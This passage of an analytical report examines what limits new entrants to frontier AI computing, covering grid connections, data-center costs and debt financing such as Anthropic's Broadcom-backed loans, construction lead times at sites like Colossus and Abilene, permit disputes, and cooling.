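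The mining companies also show that small firms, not only hyperscalers, can have a head start, because they secured power before AI developers wanted it so badly. But a small firm with a valuable grid connection can still need a very large firm to make use of it. Google guaranteed part of Fluidstack's obligations in all three deals, and the computing at River Bend is for Anthropic.

### How to tell whether connections still bind

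Utilities could partly answer now whether chips that use less power would help newcomers, by publishing how long sites of different sizes wait between requesting a connection and receiving power. If sites of 20 to 50 megawatts usually connect within a year while sites above 75 megawatts take five, a chip that cut a useful cluster's power needs to the smaller range would remove most of the wait. If both groups take five years because local substations are full or transformers are scarce, lower power needs would help newcomers much less.

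After efficient chips arrive, the price of sites with grid connections would indicate whether connections still limit computing. Each megawatt would support more computing, so buyers should pay more for a connected site if connections were still scarce. If the price fell toward the cost of an ordinary upgrade, connections would no longer be a constraint.

It would also help to know how much power the owners of finished sites leave unused. The gap in Texas between the 9.0 gigawatts approved and the 3.9 in operation doesn't show this, because many of those sites may still be under construction or waiting for chips. Owners who filled their buildings with efficient chips and still had power to spare might sell it or give it up. But if they used it for more chips within months, a newcomer that wanted a large site would still have to wait its turn for power.

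## Capital: what a cluster costs and who can borrow for it

A firm with a grid connection still needs buildings and equipment, which cost tens of billions of dollars for a gigawatt of AI computing. Almost no company can pay that from its own cash, so most would have to borrow. A new chip's effect on concentration therefore depends partly on whether lenders will finance clusters that use it.

### The price of a gigawatt

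Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that a typical AI data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. IT equipment accounts for $30 billion of this, and land, buildings, and electrical and cooling equipment account for the other $14 billion. The cost is closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, because some of that power doesn't reach the servers.

Other estimates seem to disagree partly because some count a gigawatt of power for the whole facility and others count a gigawatt for the IT equipment alone. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) gives the broker Bernstein's estimate as $35 billion per gigawatt, or $5.9 million for each rack of Nvidia's GB200 system and its share of the site. That implies about 5,900 racks, roughly the number that a gigawatt of facility power can run. A gigawatt of IT power can run about 7,700 racks at 130 kilowatts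 each, which would cost $45 billion at Bernstein's price, almost exactly Epoch's figure.

Nvidia's own estimate in 2025 was $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. Bernstein thought the company was anticipating more expensive GPUs, and prices have risen since. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, expects a gigawatt of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems to cost up to $47 billion, as Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports.

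A gigawatt of custom chips, such as Google's TPUs, costs less than a gigawatt of Nvidia's GPUs, but computing on them isn't always cheaper. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Costs Twice As Much As Google And Amazon’s Custom AI* (2026) reports Morgan Stanley's estimates that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs costs twice as much as a gigawatt of TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, and that Nvidia's chips do two to eight times as many operations per watt. The top of that range compares Nvidia's 4-bit speed with the other chips' 8-bit speed. With 8-bit figures for all three, Blackwell's latest version does 6.0 trillion operations per second per watt, the TPU 4.3 trillion and Trainium 2.5 trillion. If a gigawatt of either custom chip costs half as much as a gigawatt of Blackwell, computing is about 30% cheaper on TPUs than on Blackwell and about 20% more expensive on Trainium.

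### From purchase price to annual cost

To compare equipment with electricity, we need to turn a purchase price into a yearly cost. The capital recovery factor does this. It is the share of the price that the owner has to pay each year to recover the whole sum, with interest at rate r, over a life of n years:

r(1+r)^n / ((1+r)^n − 1)

At 6.5% over five years the factor is 0.24, so $1 billion of equipment costs $240 million a year. Epoch AI uses 0.24 for servers and networks (other combinations of rate and lifetime give the same number) and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer. With these factors, the $44 billion estimate becomes $7.2 billion a year for IT equipment and $1.8 billion a year for everything else.

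Epoch's own model gives a slightly lower annual cost, about $8.5 billion per gigawatt of IT power, even though it also includes electricity, maintenance, staff, taxes and water. It uses different price estimates and assumes that a US hyperscaler owns and runs the site.

The model's electricity bill is easy to work out. The site has a PUE of 1.14, uses 71% of its capacity on average and pays 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour:

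1,000,000 kW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million

That is about 7% of the annual cost, so computing would be only that much cheaper even if the chips and the rest of the site used no electricity. The earlier best guess was that a tenfold more efficient accelerator would reduce the whole site's power use about 2.1-fold, including the power saved on cooling. In this model, that would save about $310 million a year, or less than 4% of the annual cost.

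Electricity may cost more than this. Bernstein estimates the annual electricity bill for a gigawatt of capacity at $1.3 billion, assuming 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and no idle capacity. Foxconn also estimates $1.3 billion, and puts hardware depreciation at six times that amount. If Epoch's site paid 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would make up about 12% of its costs.

An efficient chip would also save on construction, since the same computing would need fewer transformers and chillers. If all non-IT costs fell 2.1-fold along with electricity costs, the total saving would be about $1.3 billion a year, or 15%. That would help, but it wouldn't let a small firm afford a frontier cluster.

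Saving power is worth much more to an owner that can't get any more of it, but the owner has to buy more equipment to use the power it saves. Filling a one-gigawatt site with 2.1 times as much computing would take about $63 billion of IT equipment instead of $30 billion, unless the new chip also cost less per operation.

Annual cost depends far more on how long the equipment lasts than on how much power it uses. Epoch puts it at about $13 billion if the IT equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven, a difference of about ten times the electricity bill.

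### How Anthropic borrowed almost $50 billion

In November 2025 Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. About $34.5 billion of that pays for computing equipment and $15.2 billion for the sites.

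The equipment is more than a gigawatt of TPU systems. Investors led by Apollo, a large asset manager, lend to a company that exists only for this transaction. That company buys the racks, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the investors from the lease payments. The racks are collateral, so the investors can recover money by selling them if Anthropic stops paying. The investors release the loan in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the company never borrows much for racks that haven't been delivered.

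The loan has three parts, called tranches, with different terms.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasuries | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Last |

Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, supports the first two tranches because the deal helps it sell chips. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or sell the racks, and it then covers what those investors are still owed. In its report for the quarter to May 2026, Broadcom puts its maximum exposure at $29 billion. It then held $19.6 billion in cash and owed $66.7 billion, but its operations had brought in $10.5 billion that quarter.

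Repaying a $30 billion loan over five years costs about $7.1 billion a year at 5.75% interest and $7.6 billion at 8.5%. The difference of about $0.5 billion a year is close to the annual electricity bill for a one-gigawatt cluster. The credit behind the loan can therefore matter about as much as the cluster's electricity in determining whether a firm can afford it.

Broadcom's promise explains only part of that gap, because A2 investors also get their money back before B investors do. Epoch therefore treats 2.75 percentage points as the most the promise could be worth. That limit seems right for a small change in the loan. But without Broadcom, investors would have had to risk $34.5 billion on Anthropic and its racks instead of $4.5 billion, and they might have wanted more than 8.5% or refused to lend so much.

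The other $15.2 billion is for building five sites with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power, including the three that Fluidstack leased from bitcoin mining companies. Project companies borrow the money and own the buildings, Fluidstack supplies the capacity to Anthropic, and Google's partial guarantee covers all five sites. The debt comes to about $10.6 million per megawatt. That is three-quarters of Epoch's 2025 estimate of the cost of everything except IT equipment, so the developers presumably put in their own money as well.

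Even with Google's support, the $3.2 billion of debt for TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site carries 7.75% interest, two percentage points more than the A2 tranche. Epoch suggests that investors were worried about construction delays and the limits on Google's support. In return for that support, Google received the right to buy shares in TeraWulf.

### Who else could borrow this way

Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. Anthropic did not need $50 billion in cash or a long record of profits. Much of the financing came together in early 2026, before its revenue jumped to an annual rate of more than $47 billion in May. Investors also lent $4.5 billion that nobody guaranteed. On this reading, capital is a weaker barrier than the total cost suggests, because a firm with good prospects can use outside money.

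But Broadcom supports 87% of the equipment loan, and Google stands behind the rent at the sites. Both companies sell or profit from the chips that Anthropic will use. Unlike an ordinary newcomer, Anthropic already used more computing power than all but two other developers. The deals are good evidence that a leading developer can build without a hyperscaler's cash, but much weaker evidence that a developer could do so without a giant company's credit.

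A second, larger deal followed in October 2026. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes $63 billion of financing to supply Anthropic with more Broadcom accelerators, with deliveries starting in 2027. Broadcom again supports only the part of the debt with the first claim on the equipment. The companies did not disclose the size of that part. However, 杨, in *四大华尔街巨头630亿美元豪掷Anthropic算力，博通为芯片残值托底*, links to a report from earlier that month of $42 billion in senior debt backed by Broadcom's credit and $18 billion in junior debt.

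If the final deal kept those proportions, Broadcom's share of the risk fell from 87% to about 70%, and investors took on roughly four times as much unsupported debt as before. That favors Epoch's reading, although Broadcom's total exposure still more than doubled.

It probably couldn't keep guaranteeing debt at this rate. The financing platform behind the first deal is meant to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing for leading AI developers through 2028, according to Apollo (2026). At the first deal's price of about $35 billion a gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost $700 billion, 87% of which is about $600 billion. Either investors will have to lend much more based on the developers' credit alone, or the platform will need other guarantors.

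Smaller cloud companies borrow in a similar way, using their customers' credit. At a panel that The Information published as sponsored content, an executive of the cloud company Nebius said Meta had agreed to buy any GPU capacity that Nebius didn't sell to others, which let Nebius "utilize Meta's credit". Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said capital markets would always finance contracts with investment-grade customers. Both companies were promoting their business, but their account fits the Anthropic deals.

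Developers without such a partner have far less to spend. Thinking Machines, a well-known AI start-up, had raised $2 billion in its first round and an undisclosed sum from Nvidia, but its attempt to raise more at a valuation of about $50 billion had stalled by early 2026, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. In May 2026 it ordered 5,000 GPUs for $472 million, which is about 0.01 gigawatts of computing, and a full gigawatt would cost roughly a hundred times as much.

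### The largest firms need lenders too

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*), nearly three times what they spent two years earlier (Chang 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Not all of this money goes to AI, but at $44 billion a gigawatt, the full amount would pay for about 16 gigawatts of capacity.

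The cash from their operations no longer covers this comfortably. Fitzgerald calculates that the four firms' combined twelve-month free cash flow, which is the cash left from operations after capital spending, fell by 70% in a year, from $209 billion to $62 billion. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative for Amazon (−$33.5 billion), Google's parent Alphabet (−$9.1 billion) and Meta (−$2.1 billion). Only Microsoft's was positive, at $18.6 billion, partly because some suppliers had delivered computing capacity late.

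The rating agency S&P expects six large owners (these four, Oracle and SpaceX) to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and not to recover until 2029, according to 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, a Chinese report on the quarter's results. Alphabet had also committed to $924 billion of future purchases and $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun.

So the hyperscalers' advantage now lies more in their ability to raise money cheaply than in their spare cash. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Meta still holds over $82 billion in cash and securities, and is creating a class of shares that it could sell without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control. Meta has also agreed to put up only 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of sites in Louisiana and Texas, which it will then lease. Lenders have much better reasons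 to offer such terms to Meta than to smaller firms.

This advantage would carry over to a new chip, because Meta's credit doesn't depend on what it buys. It could shrink if investors lose patience and the hyperscalers have to slow their spending. Meta's shares fell 7% after its results, and Alphabet's fell more than 12% after its own. But lenders who became nervous about Alphabet would be unlikely to lend more freely to a start-up.

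### How far a cheaper chip would lower the bill

A cheaper accelerator would reduce the minimum budget for a given amount of computing, but accelerators are only part of the bill. In Bernstein's breakdown, GPUs account for 39% of capital costs, and Nvidia's gross profit on them makes up about 29% of the total. A rival that sold equally good chips at cost could lower capital costs by more than a quarter without any new physics. Custom chips, whose makers take smaller margins, lower them by about 19%.

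The table applies Bernstein's figures to a hypothetical accelerator that uses a tenth of the energy, costs a tenth as much per operation, or both. It shows the capital, in billions of dollars, needed to match the computing capacity of today's one-gigawatt site. When the accelerator uses a tenth of the energy, infrastructure costs fall 2.1-fold, in proportion to the site's power use.

| Accelerator | Accelerators | Other computing equipment | Buildings, power and cooling | Total |
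|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's GPUs | 13.7 | 6.5 | 14.8 | 35.0 |
| A tenth of the energy | 13.7 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 27.2 |
| A tenth of the price | 1.4 | 6.5 | 14.8 | 22.7 |
| A tenth of both | 1.4 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 14.9 |

In the best case the bill falls about 2.3-fold, to $15 billion, which would still be far too much for a start-up the size of Thinking Machines. The cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents in the earlier examples would cost about $1.6 billion instead of $3.8 billion. A well-funded start-up or a national research program might be able to afford the lower price. The largest firms could get more than twice the computing for the same money.

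Even these savings may be optimistic, because a GPU's price includes memory that a new accelerator would probably need too. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that memory makes up about a quarter of the cost of a Vera Rubin rack. If a photonic rack needed the same memory, the memory alone would cost about $2 million. An analog chip that stored weights where it used them might avoid much of this expense, at least for running models.

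### Lending against an untested chip

A new chip could be cheaper to buy and still harder to finance. Suppose a lender finances the full price of $100 million worth of racks at 8.5% over five years. After two years the borrower still owes about $65 million. If the borrower then goes bankrupt and the racks sell for $50 million, the lender loses $15 million. If nobody else can use the racks, the lender loses the whole $65 million.

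GPUs are fairly good collateral because many firms know how to use them. In a panel published by The Information, Robbins said that CoreWeave's older Nvidia chips, such as the A100, were still earning strong returns well beyond their expected lifespan. CoreWeave has an interest in lenders believing this, but lenders can at least look up what old GPUs rent for. A photonic accelerator would have no resale price or rental history, perhaps only one customer, and software that few engineers knew.

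A cautious lender might demand repayment sooner, which would hurt the borrower more than a higher interest rate. Raising the rate from 5.75% to 8.5% on a five-year loan increases the annual payments by less than 8%. Shortening the 8.5% loan from five years to three increases them by 54%, from $25 million to $39 million on $100 million of equipment. The new chips would have to be about 35% cheaper to bring the payments back to $25 million. A lender might also finance only half the price, leaving the buyer to cover the other half in cash.

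Some lenders have already accepted accelerators other than Nvidia's as collateral. In February 2026, Reuters' *AMD to backstop $300 million Crusoe loan, The Information reports* described a loan from Goldman Sachs to Crusoe, a cloud start-up, secured by AMD's chips and related equipment. AMD promised to rent the chips itself if Crusoe couldn't find customers. According to Reuters, that let Crusoe borrow at about 6%, much less than it would otherwise have paid. Ben's Bites' *AMD agrees to backstop a $300M loan from Goldman Sachs for Crusoe* relays The Information's description of the loan as the first known case of AMD chips backing debt.

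AMD is a large, established company and its chips are GPUs too, yet Crusoe apparently still needed a promise from AMD to get a good rate. The TPU loans are more encouraging, since the B tranche depends only on Anthropic's payments and the racks. But TPUs have been in use for years, and Google runs millions of them. None of these loans has a photonic or analog chip as collateral, so the terms for one are a guess, though they would probably be worse than those for AMD's chips.

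A start-up couldn't easily solve the problem the way Broadcom and AMD did. Its promise to buy back or rent its own chips would be worth little, because whatever ruined the start-up would also make the chips lose their value. It would need a stronger company to make the promise, most likely a hyperscaler or a large chip maker, which might want shares or the first chips in exchange. According to 杨, Nvidia announced in August 2026 that it would work with six financial institutions to mobilize more than $500 billion for AI construction and help customers pay for its chips. A rival would have to compete with that financing as well as with Nvidia's GPUs.

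A large customer's contract could take the place of a guarantee. Lenders like commitments such as OpenAI's order from Cerebras, whatever they think of wafer-scale chips. The hyperscalers could also buy untested chips with money borrowed on their general credit, since their lenders wouldn't need to value the chips.

A much better chip would also reduce the value of the GPUs that secure existing loans. 王 notes that if hardware improves faster than expected, owners may have to write down the value of their existing hardware. A hyperscaler could probably absorb that loss, but a small cloud company that still owed five years of payments on its GPUs might not be able to. Some owners would then fail, and the survivors could buy their sites. But the failed owners' GPUs would also reach the second-hand market, where a university that could not afford them new might be able to buy some, if it had enough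 electricity to run them.

### The loan that would settle it

The clearest test of whether weak collateral holds back new kinds of chip would be to compare two loans to the same borrower at about the same time, one for GPUs and one for a new kind of accelerator. Neither loan should be backed by a chip maker's guarantee or a contract with a giant customer, and both should give lenders the same claim on the borrower's assets. If the loans had similar interest rates and lengths and covered a similar share of the purchase price, weak collateral would not be much of a barrier. If lenders would finance the new accelerator for only two or three years, or for only half its price, it would have to be far cheaper than a GPU before small firms could use it.

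So far lenders have had to estimate what a rack of TPUs or AMD chips would bring in a forced sale. A default that led to such a sale would give them an actual price. For newer chips, the rents that one- and two-year-old machines earn on the open market would be a reasonable substitute for a sale price.

Another useful measure is the share of loans like Anthropic's that has no large company's backing. If that share keeps growing, and developers outside the top few start to borrow billions without such backing, capital will be less of an obstacle for newcomers, whatever chip they use. Comparing the interest rates on backed and unbacked senior tranches sold at the same time would show how much the backing lowers borrowing costs, but rates are rarely public and tranches are rarely comparable.

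## Construction and equipment lead times

A firm with power and money still has to put up buildings and wait for equipment such as gas turbines, large transformers and switchgear (the switches and breakers that control high-voltage circuits). Firms that have already built are ahead by however long this takes. But SpaceXAI, which didn't exist before 2023, has built the fastest.

### Dating a site from satellite images

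Epoch AI tracks three milestones at large sites: the start of land clearing or building work, the first sign of operation, and the point when facility power capacity reaches one gigawatt. It usually gets the first date from blurry satellite images that are available about every three days. Sharper images are less frequent but show roofs, chillers and generators. Epoch normally assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, to allow time for fitting out the interior and installing racks. It assumes a later start if cooling or power equipment is missing. Permits show the number and size of the generators.

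Some of these dates are well supported. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, an infrared drone video in August 2026 showed heat leaving four of the six tents in one part of Meta's Prometheus site, while the gas plant beside them ran at 69% of capacity. Other dates are estimated from rules of thumb, including the one for the newest buildings at New Carlisle, which is based on a guess about when their roofs were finished.

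The table gives Epoch's dates for the five largest sites, with the months since work began in brackets. The last column shows Epoch's estimates of IT power multiplied by its default PUEs.

| Site | Start of work | First operation | 1 GW of facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 (8) | June 2026 (16) |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | June 2025 (16) | March 2026 (25) |
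| Stargate Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 (16) | November 2026 (29) |
| Fairwater Atlanta | April 2023 | October 2025 (30) | None projected |
| Prometheus | April 2022 | September 2025 (41) | Not yet |

Building a gigawatt of data center capacity has taken between 16 and 29 months, except at Meta's Prometheus site, where the figure is 41 months. Meta cleared the first land there before demand for AI took off, so the longer time is a poor guide to how fast the company can build now.

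Large sites also tend to run late. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to pass a gigawatt in January 2026, Colossus 2 in February and Abilene in July. By the dates in the table, they were two, four and four months late. Abilene's schedule slipped partly because Epoch AI got better evidence. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI moved the dates back in April after a post by Oracle implied that only 200 megawatts were running.

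### What made Colossus fast

SpaceXAI, then called xAI, reportedly built its first Memphis cluster in 122 days after hearing that it would take two years. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives a similar figure of 131 days from the start of work on April 24, 2024, until the site had 100,000 H100-equivalents running.

The company could do this because it moved into a former Electrolux building, so it didn't have to pour foundations or put up a roof. It also used mobile generators instead of waiting for the grid. The cluster started up four months after the first generators arrived, according to Cleanview, a firm that tracks data center projects. By May 2025 the local utility was supplying 150 megawatts and the company had asked for 150 more. A third substation was apparently not connected until early 2026. The 122 days are therefore the time to a first working cluster, and the permanent power supply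 took well over a year longer.

Colossus 2 followed the same plan. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that the company bought a million-square-foot warehouse in March 2025. By early September it had installed enough chillers for about 200 megawatts, but the gas turbines were not fully connected. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first computing to October. The turbines are just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, on the site of a former Duke Energy power plant. Epoch suggests that the company may have chosen Mississippi to get approval faster.

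### The price in permits and lawsuits

In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued over 27 gas turbines that it says the company was running in Southaven without air permits. Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP, says in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* that the turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year and are half a mile from homes. Residents have also proposed a class action over the noise, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*.

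The US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's suit against xAI (Moon, 2026, *Justice Department backs xAI in NAACP lawsuit over data center pollution*). Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, warned that shutting down the turbines would disrupt the state's economy, according to the news site Our Tupelo. But on October 30 the judge let the case go ahead (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). State regulators approved permits in March for a permanent gas plant, which xAI expects to finish in early 2027.

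The suit seeks up to $124,400 for each day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). At that rate, a year of violations would come to $45 million, about 0.1% of what Colossus 2 had cost by June. If the court counted each turbine separately, the total would be $1.2 billion. For comparison, Colossus 2 went from the start of work to operation eight months faster than New Carlisle. A gigawatt of computing costs $8.5 billion a year in Epoch's model, so providing Colossus 2's first 239 megawatts for eight months would cost about $1.4 billion.

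Fines alone might therefore not deter a rich company in a hurry. The NAACP is also asking for an order to stop the turbines, which would be much more serious. SpaceX, which now owns the company, lists injunctions and revoked permits among the risks to its AI business, according to the news site The Decoder. It still plans to buy $2.8 billion of turbines over three years.

### Who gets turbines and transformers first

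Getting power to a data center often takes longer than constructing the building. The shell takes 18 to 24 months to build in most US markets, but the average wait for power is four years (Lovely 2026, *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, citing the property firm JLL).

According to Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase*, Meta's data center tents took half as long to build as its earlier buildings at the same site, which took two to three years. Meta began clearing land for one group of tents in June 2025 and had roofs on them by January 2026. By the end of August, 12 tents looked finished but stood idle because their gas plants weren't ready. Six of them may have to wait until mid-2028.

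At Abilene, the on-site gas plant took 13 months to build, according to Cleanview. The first two buildings could also use a 200-megawatt substation that dates from 2022, two years before work on the data center began (Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*). These figures don't show how long a new customer would wait today for a turbine, a large transformer or switchgear, because they leave out the time between order and delivery.

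A large buyer can shorten that wait with a framework order, which commits it to a set volume over several years in return for reserved places in the manufacturer's schedule. A firm with ten projects can send each delivery to whichever site is ready, so it takes less risk than a firm with one project, which may have to pay for a turbine before it knows whether it will get its permits.

A single buyer can take much of a turbine rental company's supply. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that xAI accounted for 67% of the order book of Solaris, which leases gas turbines. The two companies were setting up a joint venture, 49.9% owned by xAI, to hold about 900 megawatts of turbines. Solaris had about 425 megawatts left to offer, and SemiAnalysis expected xAI to take that too.

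xAI was a newcomer when it placed the orders, so a large order seems to matter more to this supplier than a long history. One supplier tells us little about the makers of transformers or switchgear. If they also favor large orders, small buyers would still be at a disadvantage with new kinds of chip, since any accelerator needs electrical equipment.

A more efficient chip would reduce the equipment needed for a given amount of computing power. The ten turbines at Abilene average 36 megawatts each. By the earlier power estimates, and not counting spares, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents needs three or four turbines of that size today and would need two with an accelerator ten times as efficient. As with grid connections, everyone's wait would get shorter only if firms used the new chip to cut their orders.

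### How much the newcomer proves

Colossus is strong evidence that a firm can build one of the largest data centers without years of experience with them. A firm can hire another company for some of that experience. Crusoe, itself a start-up, is building the Abilene campus, which had about 3,000 workers on site in July 2025.

SpaceXAI's lead is narrow, though. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 overtook Amazon's New Carlisle site in June 2026, by 946 megawatts to 910. The two have since swapped places twice more, and the estimates are uncertain enough that the true order could have been different each time. Amazon, an incumbent, has kept pace while building on open land.

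xAI, the newcomer, was also exceptionally rich. Epoch estimates that the operating part of Colossus 2 had cost $9.1 billion by October 2025 and $35.8 billion by June 2026. SpaceX's acquisition of xAI took effect on February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Elon Musk already controlled both companies. xAI therefore reached the first stage before SpaceX owned it, but a far larger company has backed much of the growth since then.

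Other companies may find the method harder to copy. The US Environmental Protection Agency has ruled that turbines like those in Southaven need permits before they run. Large empty buildings near gas pipelines and high-capacity power lines are also limited in number, and xAI has taken at least two. It seems that companies can build faster by spending more, though perhaps only a few dozen in the world could afford to. A better chip would change this little, because the turbines, the warehouse and the lawyers cost the same whichever chips are in the racks.

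### Neighbors

A site that uses more power needs more gas turbines and new power lines and makes more noise, so residents near a gigawatt site have the same reasons to object whatever chips it uses. In *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, Gaffney describes disputes over the pollution and permits of the dozens of temporary turbines that power SpaceXAI's expansion. A firm that used an efficient chip to build a smaller site should meet less resistance than one that used the same chip to fill a gigawatt site.

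Local rules don't always distinguish by size, however. Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI has one of its Stargate projects, has banned future data centers, and Epoch AI counts political opposition among the obstacles to the Stargate program. The Memphis city council has considered a 12-month moratorium on new data centers. On October 6, 2026, it voted 7 to 5 to postpone the decision for a second time, according to Baxtel's *xAI*.

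Such measures can protect the firms that residents are angry about. A ban on future data centers leaves existing ones running and keeps out rivals, including a newcomer planning a quiet 20-megawatt site. Opposition can therefore help the largest builders keep their head start, but it hinders them when they need to expand, which the owners of record-size sites have had to do every year.

### Buildings that outlast their chips

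Chips become outdated much faster than the buildings that house them. Epoch's annual cost factor for buildings corresponds to an 11-year lifetime at 6.5% interest, compared with five years for servers. At the current pace of improvement, new chips would be about 45 times as efficient after 11 years. An owner therefore has to expect to replace all the equipment at least once before recovering the building's cost.

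AI data center projects have reused land, buildings and electrical connections from other industries. Colossus 1 occupies an appliance maker's former building, the Southaven turbines stand on the site of a utility's former power plant, and the Lordstown project uses a Foxconn plant with its own substation. Like the bitcoin mines' grid connections, these parts should therefore keep their value when only the accelerators change. They make up a little under a third of a site's cost, by the estimates in Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

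Replacing the chips would probably also mean replacing the racks, the links inside them and much of the wiring that feeds them. It is less clear whether the cooling would have to change. At Colossus 1, the owner replaced all the air-cooled chillers with cooling towers while the site was in use. Epoch estimates that capacity fell from 340 to 268 megawatts for about seven weeks, so most of the cluster kept running. But the GPUs stayed the same in that refit, and a different accelerator might need other changes.

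Floor space could also be a constraint. Suppose a hall has room for 1,000 racks at 130 kilowatts each. If a tenfold better accelerator went into servers much like today's, each rack would draw about 63 kilowatts, and the hall would be full at about 63 megawatts, with about half its power unused. The owner would have to pack the racks more densely or add floor space. Meta's tents suggest that adding floor space takes well under a year, so the delay would be short.

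Owners have refitted ordinary data centers for AI. According to Epoch's changelog, Meta retrofitted one group of them with 129,000 H100s. But owners of AI sites often put a new kind of chip in a new building. For example, Epoch expects Amazon to install its next Trainium chips in 14 new buildings at New Carlisle and leave the existing buildings as they are.

While the old chips still earn money, an owner would probably replace them one hall at a time, because five months of computing from a gigawatt site costs about $3.5 billion to provide.

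### Timing a change of chips

If Epoch's 150 days for fitting out a building also apply to a refit, an owner could have a new accelerator running five months after clearing out an old hall. New Carlisle and Abilene each took 16 months to go from bare land to first operation, so the owner would have an 11-month lead over a newcomer that built at that pace. At its current growth rate, the record for site power slightly more than doubles in 11 months. A newcomer that found a warehouse and turbines as quickly as xAI did could cut the lead to about three months.

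To test this, the owner of an AI hall of 50 megawatts or more would have to replace its GPUs with a different kind of accelerator and report how long the hall was out of use and how much of the original construction budget it had to spend again. Satellite images can't show this, because a hall looks much the same from above whatever is in its racks. The owner's time would then be compared with how long a newcomer took to install the same accelerator at a new site of similar size, counting from its first equipment order. If the owner needed five months and the newcomer two years, the owner would keep its head start. If the owner had to gut the building and order new transformers, it would have little advantage over the newcomer.

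Manufacturers could settle whether large buyers get transformers sooner by disclosing the delivery dates they quote in the same month for orders of one and of fifty. If a buyer of one transformer waits no longer than a buyer of fifty waits for its first, reserved slots matter less than they seem to.

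## Cooling

Almost all the electricity an accelerator uses turns into heat, and the site has to remove that heat as fast as the chips produce it. Large sites do this somewhat more efficiently than small ones. With today's chips, this seems to save them only a few percent of the cost of computing, but a different kind of chip could remove that advantage or make it much bigger.

### From the chip to the outside air

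In a modern AI data center, coolant flows through a metal cold plate on each accelerator. The warm coolant leaves the rack and passes its heat to a separate loop of water, which carries the heat out of the computer hall. A chiller, which works like a refrigerator, then cools the water. An air-cooled chiller blows outside air over its coils. A water-cooled chiller passes the heat to another loop of water that runs through a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates. Epoch AI notes that the two types of chiller can differ in efficiency by up to a factor of two.

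Ordinary fans can cool a 10-kilowatt rack without any plumbing. If air warms by 15°C as it passes through, the rack needs about half a cubic meter of air a second. A 130-kilowatt rack needs about seven cubic meters a second. The front of a rack measures roughly 1.3 square meters, so the air would have to move at 20 kilometers an hour if the front were completely open, and faster in practice because the servers block most of it. Two liters of water a second would remove the same heat with the same rise in temperature.

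Few existing data centers have racks like that. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, found that racks of 4 to 5 kilowatts were still the most common and that only 24% of operators had any racks of 30 kilowatts or more. (The Uptime Institute certifies and studies data centers.)

### Average and peak PUE

Epoch AI uses a PUE of 1.14 in its cost model and 1.4 in its breakdown of a site's power. For a site with a gigawatt of IT power, these correspond to 140 and 400 megawatts of cooling and other overhead. The lower figure is a yearly average for AI sites, which includes cool nights when chillers run less, and the higher one is for a site running at full capacity. The electricity bill depends on the average, but the site needs enough chillers and a large enough grid connection for the peak.

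Part of the gap probably comes from using different sources. The average is from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. One of the two estimates behind the peak figure, 1.44, is from the Uptime Institute, whose annual survey asks operators for their average PUE. If the estimate comes from that survey, it is an average, not a peak, and it covers large data centers in general.

### What large sites save

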